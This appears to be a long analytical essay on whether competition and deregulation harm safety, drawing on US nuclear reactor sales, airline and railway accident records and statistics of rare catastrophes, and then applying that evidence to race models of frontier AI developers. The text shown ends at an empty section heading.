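Researchers have to decide which shutdowns to count. A reactor can shut down because its own equipment fails or because of a fault on the electricity grid, which the plant's owner can't control. Deregulation also changed the grid. Independent operators took over the transmission lines in many regions, and power traveled farther and in much larger amounts than the grid's designers had expected.

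Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examined grid faults between 1990 and 2011 that shut down US reactors or cut off their outside power. These faults became significantly more likely after an independent operator took over the local grid and began to run a wholesale market. The increase came mainly from unexpected disturbances caused by the new way of running the grid, especially in summer, when the lines were busiest. Tsai found no such increase in human errors or transmission equipment failures, so the results do not suggest that companies had neglected the lines.

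These events matter because a reactor still needs power for cooling after it shuts down, and losses of outside power were the most serious of the NRC's recent precursors.

Suppose the new owners prevented 30 shutdowns while the new grid arrangements caused 10. A researcher who counted all shutdowns would find that deregulation prevented a net 20. One who excluded those caused by grid faults would find that the new owners prevented 30. Both would be right, but only the first figure describes the effect of the whole reform.

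A comparison of sold and unsold reactors may miss part of the effect of wholesale markets on the grid. California created a wholesale market, but its utilities kept their two nuclear plants. If grid faults became more common at those plants too, the increase would appear in both groups and partly cancel out. Tsai avoided this problem by comparing regions according to who ran the grid, regardless of who owned the reactors. Tsai and Hausman estimated different effects, so Tsai's finding of more grid faults is compatible with Hausman's finding of fewer unsafe events at sold plants.

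### Hausman's conditions

Hausman attaches three conditions to the result. The first is that the public measures of safety are related to the risk of disaster, which nobody can measure directly. Staff cuts could weaken that relationship if they left a plant less prepared for an emergency without causing more shutdowns. At the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow from the late 1990s to 2002, employment fell by 18%, compared with about 6.5% at 24 utility plants. Six plants are too few for a firm conclusion, and the cuts may have removed jobs unrelated to safety.

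The second condition is a safety regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. NRC inspectors had identified dozens of problems at several reactors, and some of those reactors stayed out of service for more than a year during the long outages of 1996–98. The new owners bought their plants soon afterward, when the NRC's influence and the cost of a bad inspection were easy to see.

The third condition is that the plant has a profitable future. The owner of a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor could spend $20 million on a repair that lowers the annual chance of a 100-day outage by 5 percentage points. If power sells for $60 per megawatt-hour and fuel costs $7, the outage would cost about $127 million, so the repair saves an expected $6.4 million a year. An owner who plans to run the reactor for five more years would make the repair. If the price of power falls to $30, the repair saves only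 $2.8 million a year, or $14 million over the five years, so the owner would do better to skip it. Market prices encourage careful maintenance while a plant is profitable, but in this case they would discourage it, and only the regulator could insist on the repair.

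## What a finding of no effect says about catastrophes

Many of the studies of airlines, railways and reactors found no statistically significant effect on safety. A null finding is some evidence that a change in the market did no harm. That evidence is weaker the more likely the study was to miss a real effect, and the less the accidents it counted resemble catastrophes.

### How far a null finding should move belief

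The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Let α be the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect, and let β be the chance of missing a real effect of a given size. A null finding has a probability of 1 − α if there is no effect and β if there is one, so

likelihood ratio in favor of no effect = (1 − α) / β

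By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of no effect before the study by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that deregulation raised the accident rate by half. If a study with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate finds no effect, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and that probability should fall to 1/(1 + 4.75) ≈ 17%. If the study had only 10% power, the ratio is 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, and the probability should fall only to 49%.

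Several records from earlier sections fall between these extremes, or beyond them:

| Record | Suspected effect | Approximate power | Ratio in favor of no effect | Belief in the effect after a null finding, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 fatal airline accidents, ideal test | Rate doubled | 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 120 fatal airline accidents, ideal test | Rate rose by 50% | 59% | 2.3 | 30% |
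| 120 fatal airline accidents, ideal test | Rate rose by 20% | 13% | 1.1 | 48% |
| US reactor precursors, 2015–24 | Rate rose by 50% | 40% | 1.6 | 39% |
| Fatal train accidents after British privatization | Rate rose by 50% | 20% | 1.2 | 46% |

A null finding from the same 120 accidents would be strong evidence against a doubling but almost none against a 20% rise. A report of "no effect on safety" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the size of effect the study could have detected.

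The formula also treats all null findings from a study as equal, although some should lower belief in the suspected effect and others should raise it. With 80% power, the suspected effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate of exactly zero favors no effect over the suspected effect by about 50 to 1. An estimate 1.9 standard errors in the suspected direction, just short of significance, favors the suspected effect by about 4 to 1.

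A statistically insignificant result can still be informative. Davis and Wolfram's estimate that the reactor sales cut emergency shutdowns by about 30% (p = 0.09) implies a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, this estimate is about 13 times as likely if the sales had no effect as if they raised shutdowns by 20%. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of the 20% rise at about 7%. The estimate is good evidence about shutdowns but weaker evidence about meltdowns, which are much rarer.

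### No meltdowns at the sold reactors

None of the 48 reactors that US utilities sold between 1999 and 2007 has had a meltdown. If the typical sale took place in about 2002 and all 48 had kept running, they would have accumulated about 1,150 reactor-years since being sold. Several have closed, so 1,000 is a reasonable round figure.

If meltdowns happen at a rate of *r* per reactor-year, the Poisson probability of having none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−*rT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

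e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*T*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, it gives an upper bound of 3 meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues at ETH Zurich and a Swiss nuclear plant, gives the international guideline for older plants as at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The sold reactors could have had an accident rate up to 30 times that limit, and their record would still be consistent with it.

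Suppose the rate before the sales was exactly 1 in 10,000. The expected number of meltdowns in 1,000 reactor-years is then 0.1 if the sales changed nothing and 0.2 if they doubled the risk. The likelihood ratio is

e^(−0.1) / e^(−0.2) = e^(0.1) ≈ 1.1

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the sales had doubled the risk should therefore lower that to about 47.5%. The record is stronger evidence against larger increases. It is about 2.5 times as likely if the risk was unchanged as if it rose tenfold, and about 18 times as likely as if it rose thirtyfold. The sold reactors would need about 15,600 reactor-years without a meltdown, or nearly four centuries for 40 reactors, to provide as much evidence against a doubling as a null finding from a study with 80% power.

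A single meltdown would have been more informative than none. It would have favored a doubled risk over an unchanged one by about 1.8 to 1, raising the probability of a doubling from 50% to 64%. Comparing meltdown counts for the sold reactors and the 55 that utilities kept doesn't show which group was more dangerous, because both counts were zero over the same years.

The answer depends only slightly on the assumed starting rate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, by Thomas Rose (not the Rose who studied airlines) and Sweeting (2018), counts four in 14,766 reactor-years, or 2.7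 per 10,000. It treats Fukushima as one accident, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and includes a 1967 accident in Scotland that Wheatley and colleagues leave out. At this lower rate, the absence of accidents at the sold reactors favors an unchanged rate over a doubled one by 1.3 to 1.

If reactors are safer than the historical average, their clean record is even weaker evidence about whether the sales changed the risk. Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate that the risk of core damage at US reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000. At the lower figure, 1,000 reactor-years would very likely pass without a meltdown even if the sales had doubled the risk, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.01.

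### Fewer accidents, larger losses

Even a precise estimate of how often accidents happen can mislead, because accidents can become rarer and worse at the same time. This matters most when losses follow a *power law*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*x*/*u*)^(−*a*)

Here *u* is the smallest loss in the data and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more of the very large losses. Suppose a change in the market lowered the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2:

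| Size of loss | Share of accidents, exponent 1.5 | Share of accidents, exponent 1.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times the threshold | 3.2% | 6.3% | 2-fold |
| Over 100 times | 0.10% | 0.40% | 4-fold |
| Over 1,000 times | 0.0032% | 0.025% | 8-fold |

If the same change also cut the number of accidents by 30%, a study that counted accidents would show a clear improvement. But losses over 1,000 times the threshold would be 5.6 times as common as before (0.7 × 8), and the average loss per accident would double, from 3 to 6 times the threshold.

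Detecting the change in the exponent would take a great deal of data. An exponent estimated from *n* losses has a standard error of about *a*/√*n*. To have 80% power, the difference between the two exponents must be 2.8 times its own standard error, so each group needs

*n* ≈ (2.8 × √(1.5² + 1.2²) / 0.3)² ≈ 320 losses

Even then, the conclusion about extreme losses would be an extrapolation. With an exponent of 1.5, the largest of 320 losses would typically be only about 60 times the threshold, so the researcher would have to assume that the curve fitted to smaller losses continued to 1,000 times the threshold and beyond.

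### The record of nuclear losses

Nuclear power may be a real example of accident frequency and severity moving in opposite directions. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 incidents and accidents from 1946 to 2014 at power plants, mines, fuel factories and other nuclear sites. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for every death. Because smaller events often go unreported, their main analysis covers only events that cost more than $20 million.

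The rate of these events per reactor fell from the 1970s onward, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then settled at about 0.002 to 0.003 a year. Their severity changed around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island. The median loss fell from $283 million in the 44 earlier events to $77 million in the 59 later ones, but the tail of the loss distribution became much heavier.

Losses after 1980 fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. At that exponent, about one in 45 events above $20 million would cost more than $20 billion. If the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so in practice a few events account for most of the total. Fukushima alone made up nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. The expected yearly loss therefore depends on the largest accident the analyst considers possible. It is about $1.5 billion if nothing can be worse than Fukushima, but $5.5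 billion if one ten times as costly is possible.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also argue that the worst accidents are *dragon kings*, events too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. The radiation releases from Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union form a cluster well above the curve that fits smaller releases. This could happen if an accident tends to run out of control once it passes a certain point. If so, even a perfect estimate of the exponent from smaller accidents would understate the risk of the largest.

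The statistical support for dragon kings is modest. The test on radiation releases had a p-value of 0.04 but used only 15 of them, and a test on financial losses gave p-values of around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests when they use only the top 20 events.

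Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, used an enlarged set of 216 events to estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. The 2015 version had estimated the same chance for every 50 years. In an article for a general audience, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), they put the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

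### Criticism of the data and method

The evidence that nuclear losses changed around 1980 is stronger than the evidence that their tail became heavier. The test that found a difference between the two periods (p = 0.015) compares the whole distributions, so the large drop in the median could have produced the result by itself. That drop may partly reflect fuller reporting of small events, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette acknowledge. The two largest losses, Chernobyl and Fukushima, both came after 1980, but so did 59 of the 103 events. If the two largest losses were assigned at random among the 103 events, both would be in the later period about a third of the time.

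The events may also be an unrepresentative sample. Rose and Sweeting examined an earlier list of accidents by Sovacool, one of the three authors, that also relied on press reports and public records. In most countries, the number of accidents was roughly proportional to the years of reactor operation. The United States had 54 accidents, but the pattern elsewhere implied about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether US reactors had far more accidents or people had recorded them more thoroughly.

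Cost is a questionable measure of danger too. Two of the three original authors later helped build a larger database, which they describe as much higher in quality. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), which introduced it, shows that cost and danger often diverge. An earthquake in 2007 shut down seven reactors at Kashiwazaki in Japan and cost at least $12.6 billion, although the event rated zero on the international severity scale. A 1999 accident at a Japanese fuel plant killed two workers but cost no more than $300 million.

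The later database also undermines the comparison of losses before and after 1980. The shape of the tail depends on whether an accident's cost includes the safety improvements that other reactors had to make. The database includes them, and so puts the full cost of Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion, about ten times or more the earlier figure. On the same basis, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama cost $32–54 billion. Both events belong to the period that supposedly had a thin tail. The 2018 paper notes that one could leave out the improvements after Three Mile Island because they were beneficial, which would reduce its cost to $10–25 billion.

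The finding that nuclear losses are heavy-tailed survives this criticism. In the newer database, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for about 80% of the cost of 870 events at civilian facilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) had already contrasted the power law in recorded losses with the much thinner tail that engineers' risk models predicted. It is less certain that nuclear power traded moderate accidents for extreme ones. The hundredfold fall in the estimated risk of core damage at US reactors is evidence against this, since an accident that becomes twice as costly but a hundred times rarer does less harm overall. But that estimate relies on models that may miss rare accidents the plants' designers didn't plan for.

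Whatever changed around 1980 probably resulted from safety reforms, not competition. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggest comparing accidents in competitive electricity markets with those under monopoly or state ownership. The US sales provide too little data for this comparison. At 0.0025 events per reactor-year, the sold reactors would have had two or three losses above $20 million in 1,000 reactor-years, and comparing exponents requires hundreds.

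### Disasters missing from the record

A null finding can also result from what is missing from the data. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example of survivorship bias in which a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence for the diet, because nobody who lives to 100 has had one. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

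The same mistake is possible with companies. Suppose 20 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, 20 careless ones have a 5% chance, and a disaster always puts a company out of business. After 20 years, about 16 careful companies and seven careless ones remain. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find no disasters in either group and conclude that carelessness makes no difference. A researcher who studies all 40 original companies would expect to find about four disasters among the careful ones and 13 among the careless ones.

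Studies of the reactor sales largely avoid this problem because they start from a fixed list of reactors. It could still affect later years if the plants in the worst condition close first, because the remaining reactor-years would come increasingly from the better ones. A disaster can also remove a country from the data. Japan temporarily shut down its reactors after Fukushima, so a study that began during the shutdown and included only countries with running reactors would have left out the country with the worst recent accident.

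The extreme case is a disaster that kills everyone and leaves nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people will therefore underestimate such risks if they rely on the past. In their example, there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. If people are still alive at the end, the probability that an eruption happened is

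(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Survivors who took this 9% as the risk of an eruption would underestimate that risk by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in the historical record when estimating the risk of a disaster that nobody could survive.

Thomas replies that the example takes the 50% as given, but people who do not know the risk should count their survival as evidence that it is low. Over 20 such periods, humanity would be nearly 30,000 times as likely to survive if the chance of an eruption were 9% per period as if it were 50%. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the survivorship bias, so the observed frequency in a long record is a reliable guide, just as 1,000 tails in a row are good evidence that a coin rarely lands heads.

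The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow say that observers were bound to find themselves on a planet that had survived, however common disasters are. Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence people have, even if they could not have had any other. This seems right as a matter of ordinary probability.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference to the study of airlines and reactors, because their accidents leave people alive to record them. Even for a disaster that would kill everyone, we can learn little about the risk from a short record, whichever side is right. Fifty years of survival favor an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 over one of 2 in 1,000 by only 1.05 to 1 if survival counts as evidence, and favor neither if it does not.

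### When null findings add up

The clean record of the sold reactors slightly favors an unchanged risk of meltdown over a doubled one. Anyone who believes that the sales made a meltdown more likely needs separate grounds for that belief. Similarly, if one change in the market could make losses more severe by lowering the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.2, another could raise it from 1.2 to 1.5 and make the largest losses an eighth as likely.

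Some null findings are also precise enough to exclude large effects. The estimate for emergency shutdowns at the sold reactors rules out all but a small increase. Significant train accidents after British Rail's privatization were so far below the old trend that privatization is unlikely to have increased them substantially, unless the trend was badly wrong. These findings should largely reassure anyone who feared that the reforms would double the number of ordinary accidents.

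Many weak studies can together provide strong evidence if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. A null finding from a study with 20% power has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19 in favor of no effect. Ten such findings have a combined ratio of 1.19¹⁰ ≈ 5.6, slightly stronger evidence than one null finding from a study with 80% power. Averaging the ten estimates is more informative because it uses their sizes as well as their lack of significance. The average has a standard error √10 times smaller, which raises the power from 20% to about 94%. If the average is also insignificant, a 50% prior probability of an effect should fall to about 6%.

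This calculation fails if the studies share the same errors. When the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, *n* studies are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten studies are worth 1.8, and no number of studies can be worth more than two. The power of the average is then about 33%, and a null finding should lower a belief of 50% only to about 41%.

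The ten aviation studies that Elvik combined are probably closer to this second case, because they rely on many of the same accidents and assumptions. But while some of the likely errors would hide harm, slower technical progress after 1980 and the shortage of FAA inspectors would both have made deregulation look worse than it was. Finding no clear harm despite them is therefore somewhat more reassuring.

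Evidence from different industries adds up better than evidence from one industry, because the studies are less likely to share the same weaknesses. The reactor studies have a comparison group, and their main weakness, the long outages of 1996–98, has nothing to do with airlines. The British and Japanese railway studies extrapolate from earlier trends, as the airline studies do, but they cover different countries, dates and equipment. If the airline, railway and reactor records each had 40% power to detect a 50% rise in accidents, and their errors were independent, three null findings would lower the probability of such a rise from 50% to about 20%.

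All these studies, however, measure mostly ordinary accidents and incidents. Applying their results to catastrophes requires assuming that the two rise and fall together, as Hausman does for reactors. An error in that assumption would affect every study in the same way, so it would not average out. The assumption is open to some doubt. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk in civil nuclear power to factors that originate outside the system. A plant could have very few equipment failures and still have poor defenses against a flood.

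Suppose someone is 70% confident that ordinary accidents and catastrophes respond to the market in the same way, and starts with a 50% belief that a reform made catastrophes more likely. If the two do respond in the same way, proof that ordinary accidents did not increase would rule out an increase in the risk of catastrophe; otherwise, it would leave the belief at 50%. The overall belief would fall to 0.3 × 50% = 15%, a large enough change to make evidence about ordinary accidents worth having. But further studies of ordinary accidents could not push the figure below 15%. Lowering it further would take evidence about whether the two respond in the same way, such as whether emergency crews, backup equipment and flood defenses deteriorate when the market changes.

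## Applying the evidence to frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have no accident record comparable to those of airlines and nuclear plants. People who want to know whether competition makes these companies careless have therefore relied on evidence from other industries or on economic theory.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned of a "race to the bottom" in which each company cuts its spending on safety to keep up with its rivals. They argued that in the worst case, companies would cut so much that winning would barely be worthwhile. They thought the pharmaceutical industry mostly avoids this outcome through regulation, liability and market forces. In 2020 Will Hunt studied the adoption of AI in aviation, a heavily regulated industry, and found little evidence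 of such a race. Both works predate the current competition among AI developers, so they are early discussions of the problem rather than evidence of how these companies behave.

### What the International AI Safety Reports cite

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by an international panel of experts, acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. It infers from other fields that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when the market has high fixed costs, a low cost of serving each extra customer, and strong network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. AI fits the first two conditions well. The report puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million and the cost of answering a query at a few cents.

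The four works cited for the general claim provide little direct support for it, and none is a study of accidents. Two are about whether trade competition has led to a race to the bottom, one in labor standards and the other in pollution standards. Both concern rules set by governments, not safety spending by companies. The other two deal with the economics of online platforms and with companies that share intellectual property.

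As its practical example, the report describes airlines in "the early commercial aviation industry" that had thin profit margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive. It cites the 1992 journal version of Rose's survey, but Rose's own accident data begin in the 1950s, decades after commercial flying began. Rose found a statistical association between low profits and later accidents. She did not observe airlines cutting corners or show that competition lowered profits. The survey supports the narrower claim that financial weakness can make some airlines less safe.

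*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI companies, also cites Rose's 1990 study and a later one on debt, profit margins and workplace safety. It considers whether the threat of insolvency and competition could have opposite effects on how much care a company takes. It judges that they are more likely to have the same effect, but calls for more research.

The 2025 safety report also raises a concern about the opposite kind of market, in which hospitals, banks and governments depend on a few AI companies. A government might rescue those companies from failure, and they might take more risks because they expected a rescue. The report calls the evidence on this effect "mixed", citing one study of American banks. In that study, *Rethinking Moral Hazard* (2024), Pernell and Jung argue that government protection can also relieve the pressure for profits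 that leads banks to take risks. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports that they found a bigger government backstop reduced dangerous risk-taking.

In both Pernell and Jung's explanation and the usual interpretation of Rose's results, financial pressure leads to danger. But Pernell and Jung studied protection from failure, which is different from concentration. A small AI company with important military contracts might have an implicit government guarantee that a dominant company lacks.

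The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), discusses market failures in terms of incentives. Many of the people AI could harm neither make nor buy it, so companies may spend too little on preventing that harm. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Its arguments about the direction of the incentives are reasonable, but they don't show how much competition changes what companies do.

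### Models of competition among AI companies

Economists have begun to fill the gap with mathematical models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

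A simpler example shows why. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets, and each spends a fraction *s* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. When each firm chooses the *s* that is best for itself, given what the others do, the result is

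*s* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |

With four firms, every firm would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that stopped on its own would have an expected payoff of −0.27, because it would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by another firm and would have no chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

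That critical size also determines whether richer firms are safer. More resources per firm always speed up arrival, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe below the cutoff and increase it above. On this theory, Rose's finding that profitable airlines have fewer accidents would carry over to AI only if there were few enough developers. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

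Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Here each lab has its own computing power, spends a fixed 5% of it on safety, and chooses how much of the rest to spend on making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research time to reduce later dangers. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least

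*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Both terms grow with *N*, the first because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all labs, and the second because each lab has more rivals to beat. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0825. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the threshold would be 0.0025, since no lab could gain on another.

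In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose *κ* so that three labs would produce it, so these numbers are not estimates. A common rule would reduce the risk for three racing labs from 75% to 5.8% in the main scenario, and from 25% to 3.8% in an alternative one.

The effect of adding a lab also depends on how the labs' hazards combine. In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard stays constant if the labs keep the same pace, so adding a lab affects risk only by changing incentives. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, adding labs beyond three can make each one race less hard. Total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs, because there are more labs where an accident could happen.

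The conclusion depends even more on what happens during a delay. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The prize for being first also matters. In Gan's model, any number of labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they immediately published all their discoveries, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication would be delayed and incomplete, so it would have a smaller effect.

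*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes how competition can increase safety spending. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and wins business from its rivals. Agencies that coordinated to maximize their joint profits would ignore the business won from rivals, since one agency's gain is another's loss. Competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than coordinating ones would.

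Adding competitors doesn't always increase safety. In Tsoy's equations, when products are halfway between unrelated and identical, an agency's own gain from a small cut in its costs is 1.33 times the industry's gain with two agencies and twice the industry's gain with four. But each agency sells less when there are four, so its own gain is 23% smaller than with two. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, moving from two agencies to four reduces the safety investment behind each chatbot by about 13%. The developer's spending counteracts this fall because one improvement serves every agency, and with enough agencies total investment rises again.

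| | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Developers racing to AGI | Developers racing to lead the market | Businesses using one developer's model |
| What safety costs | Speed | Delay | Money for data and training |
| Who suffers from an accident | Everyone | Every developer, through the loss of its business | Mainly the business responsible |
| Effect of competition | More danger | More danger | More safety than under coordination, but not always more with each added firm |

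The models can all be right, because they describe different harms and different firms. More competition could lead businesses to prevent embarrassing chatbot errors and developers to take greater risks of catastrophe. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The airline and reactor studies mostly concern accidents that cost the responsible company money, as in Tsoy's model, and neither industry offered a huge prize to the first company to reach a new level of technology. A finding that airline competition did no harm is therefore weak evidence against the race that the other two models describe.

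### Comparing AI companies with airlines and reactors

A study of AI companies would first have to measure the market. "Competition" could mean rivalry among developers of frontier models or among the many companies that build products on them, and a policy can affect the two differently. According to the 2025 safety report, *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are likely to increase competition among application companies, but their effect on competition among developers is uncertain. Profit margins are also harder to interpret than for airlines. A developer with a large loss can still have plenty of cash if it is spending billions of dollars of investors' money on growth, while another with the same loss and no willing investors may have to cut safety staff.

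Researchers have few companies to compare, whichever measure they choose. Rose studied 35 airlines, and the reactor studies covered 103 reactors. With five developers, the correlation between a measure of competition and a measure of safety would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Even a real and important relationship would usually produce a weaker correlation.

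Researchers also have no agreed measure of exposure. Suppose one developer has six incidents, 300 million users and 2 million hours of work by AI *agents*, which are systems that act with little human involvement. Another has four incidents, 50 million users and 4 million agent-hours. The first developer's incident rate is a quarter of the second's per user, but three times the second's per agent-hour. Neither rate covers the danger from models that a developer has trained but not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, allows for this gap between internal and public capabilities by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and risky only after a delay. Outside researchers would face a similar delay in observing new capabilities, and internal use might create risks before then.

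AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The airline accident rate fell by about 7% a year, so a 50% change in risk took almost six years. Suppose AI incidents per hour of use doubled every six months because people were giving agents harder and more dangerous tasks. A merger that raised the rate by half would have the same effect as three and a half months of ordinary change. To detect the merger's effect, researchers would have to know the underlying trend far more precisely than Savage or Rose knew the trend in aviation.

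A comparison group would help, as it did for the reactor sales, but the estimates would be biased because rivals in a race respond to each other. In one of Gan's examples, three labs each use 50% of their computing power to make models more capable. One lab then cuts its share to almost zero, and its rivals cut theirs to 35%. A difference-in-differences study would subtract the rivals' 15-point fall from the first lab's fall of about 50 points, giving an estimated effect of about 35 points. This would understate the effect on the first lab and miss the slowdown among its rivals.

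It is uncertain whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible commitment by one company to make the others slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint has this effect only if the ratio of the prize to the value of a company that does not win it exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of companies. This threshold is 3 for three companies and 8 for four. Below it, rivals speed up. Using unaffected companies as a comparison group could therefore bias a study in either direction.

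The most important difference may be the strength of safety regulation. Airlines and reactor owners competed under agencies that could ground aircraft or close plants. Hausman made such oversight a condition for applying the reactor results. Rules for AI developers are much newer, and some of the developers' main commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, for example, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

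In Gan's model, with no limit on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% if every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the added safety by racing faster. With the same safety effort and a common pace, the probability would be 4%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate how rules that improve safety at a given speed can leave the incentive to race in place.

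Finally, an AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere, including the competitors of the company that built the system. An airline crash usually leaves other airlines in business. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because after Three Mile Island the owners of other reactors had to pay for safety improvements. But even a meltdown does not threaten every reactor owner's survival. If companies ignore part of a shared danger, a market with many companies may be riskier, and researchers could not detect that added risk in airline data.

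The absence of an AI catastrophe so far can't fill this gap. Suppose five companies have each worked at the frontier for five years, which makes 25 company-years. By the rule of three, a clean record is consistent with a risk of up to 12% per company per year. It favors an annual risk of 1% over one of 2% by only about 1.3 to 1, and this evidence comes mostly from older, less capable models.

Some parts of the comparison are sound. A developer that earns $30 billion a year by selling access to its models loses about $82 million in sales each day they are offline. Like the owner of a reactor, it has a strong reason to prevent faults that interrupt its service. Reputation should also matter, especially if business customers can easily switch to another developer after their data leaks. The 2025 safety report suggests that, over the long term, the threat to reputation might encourage safety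 more than short-term competition discourages it.

These incentives have the same limits here as in the older industries. Customers can notice an outage or a leak but not a small chance of catastrophe. The cost of downtime can even discourage caution, since taking a model offline to investigate a possible danger costs as much per day as an accidental outage.

### What AI incidents can show

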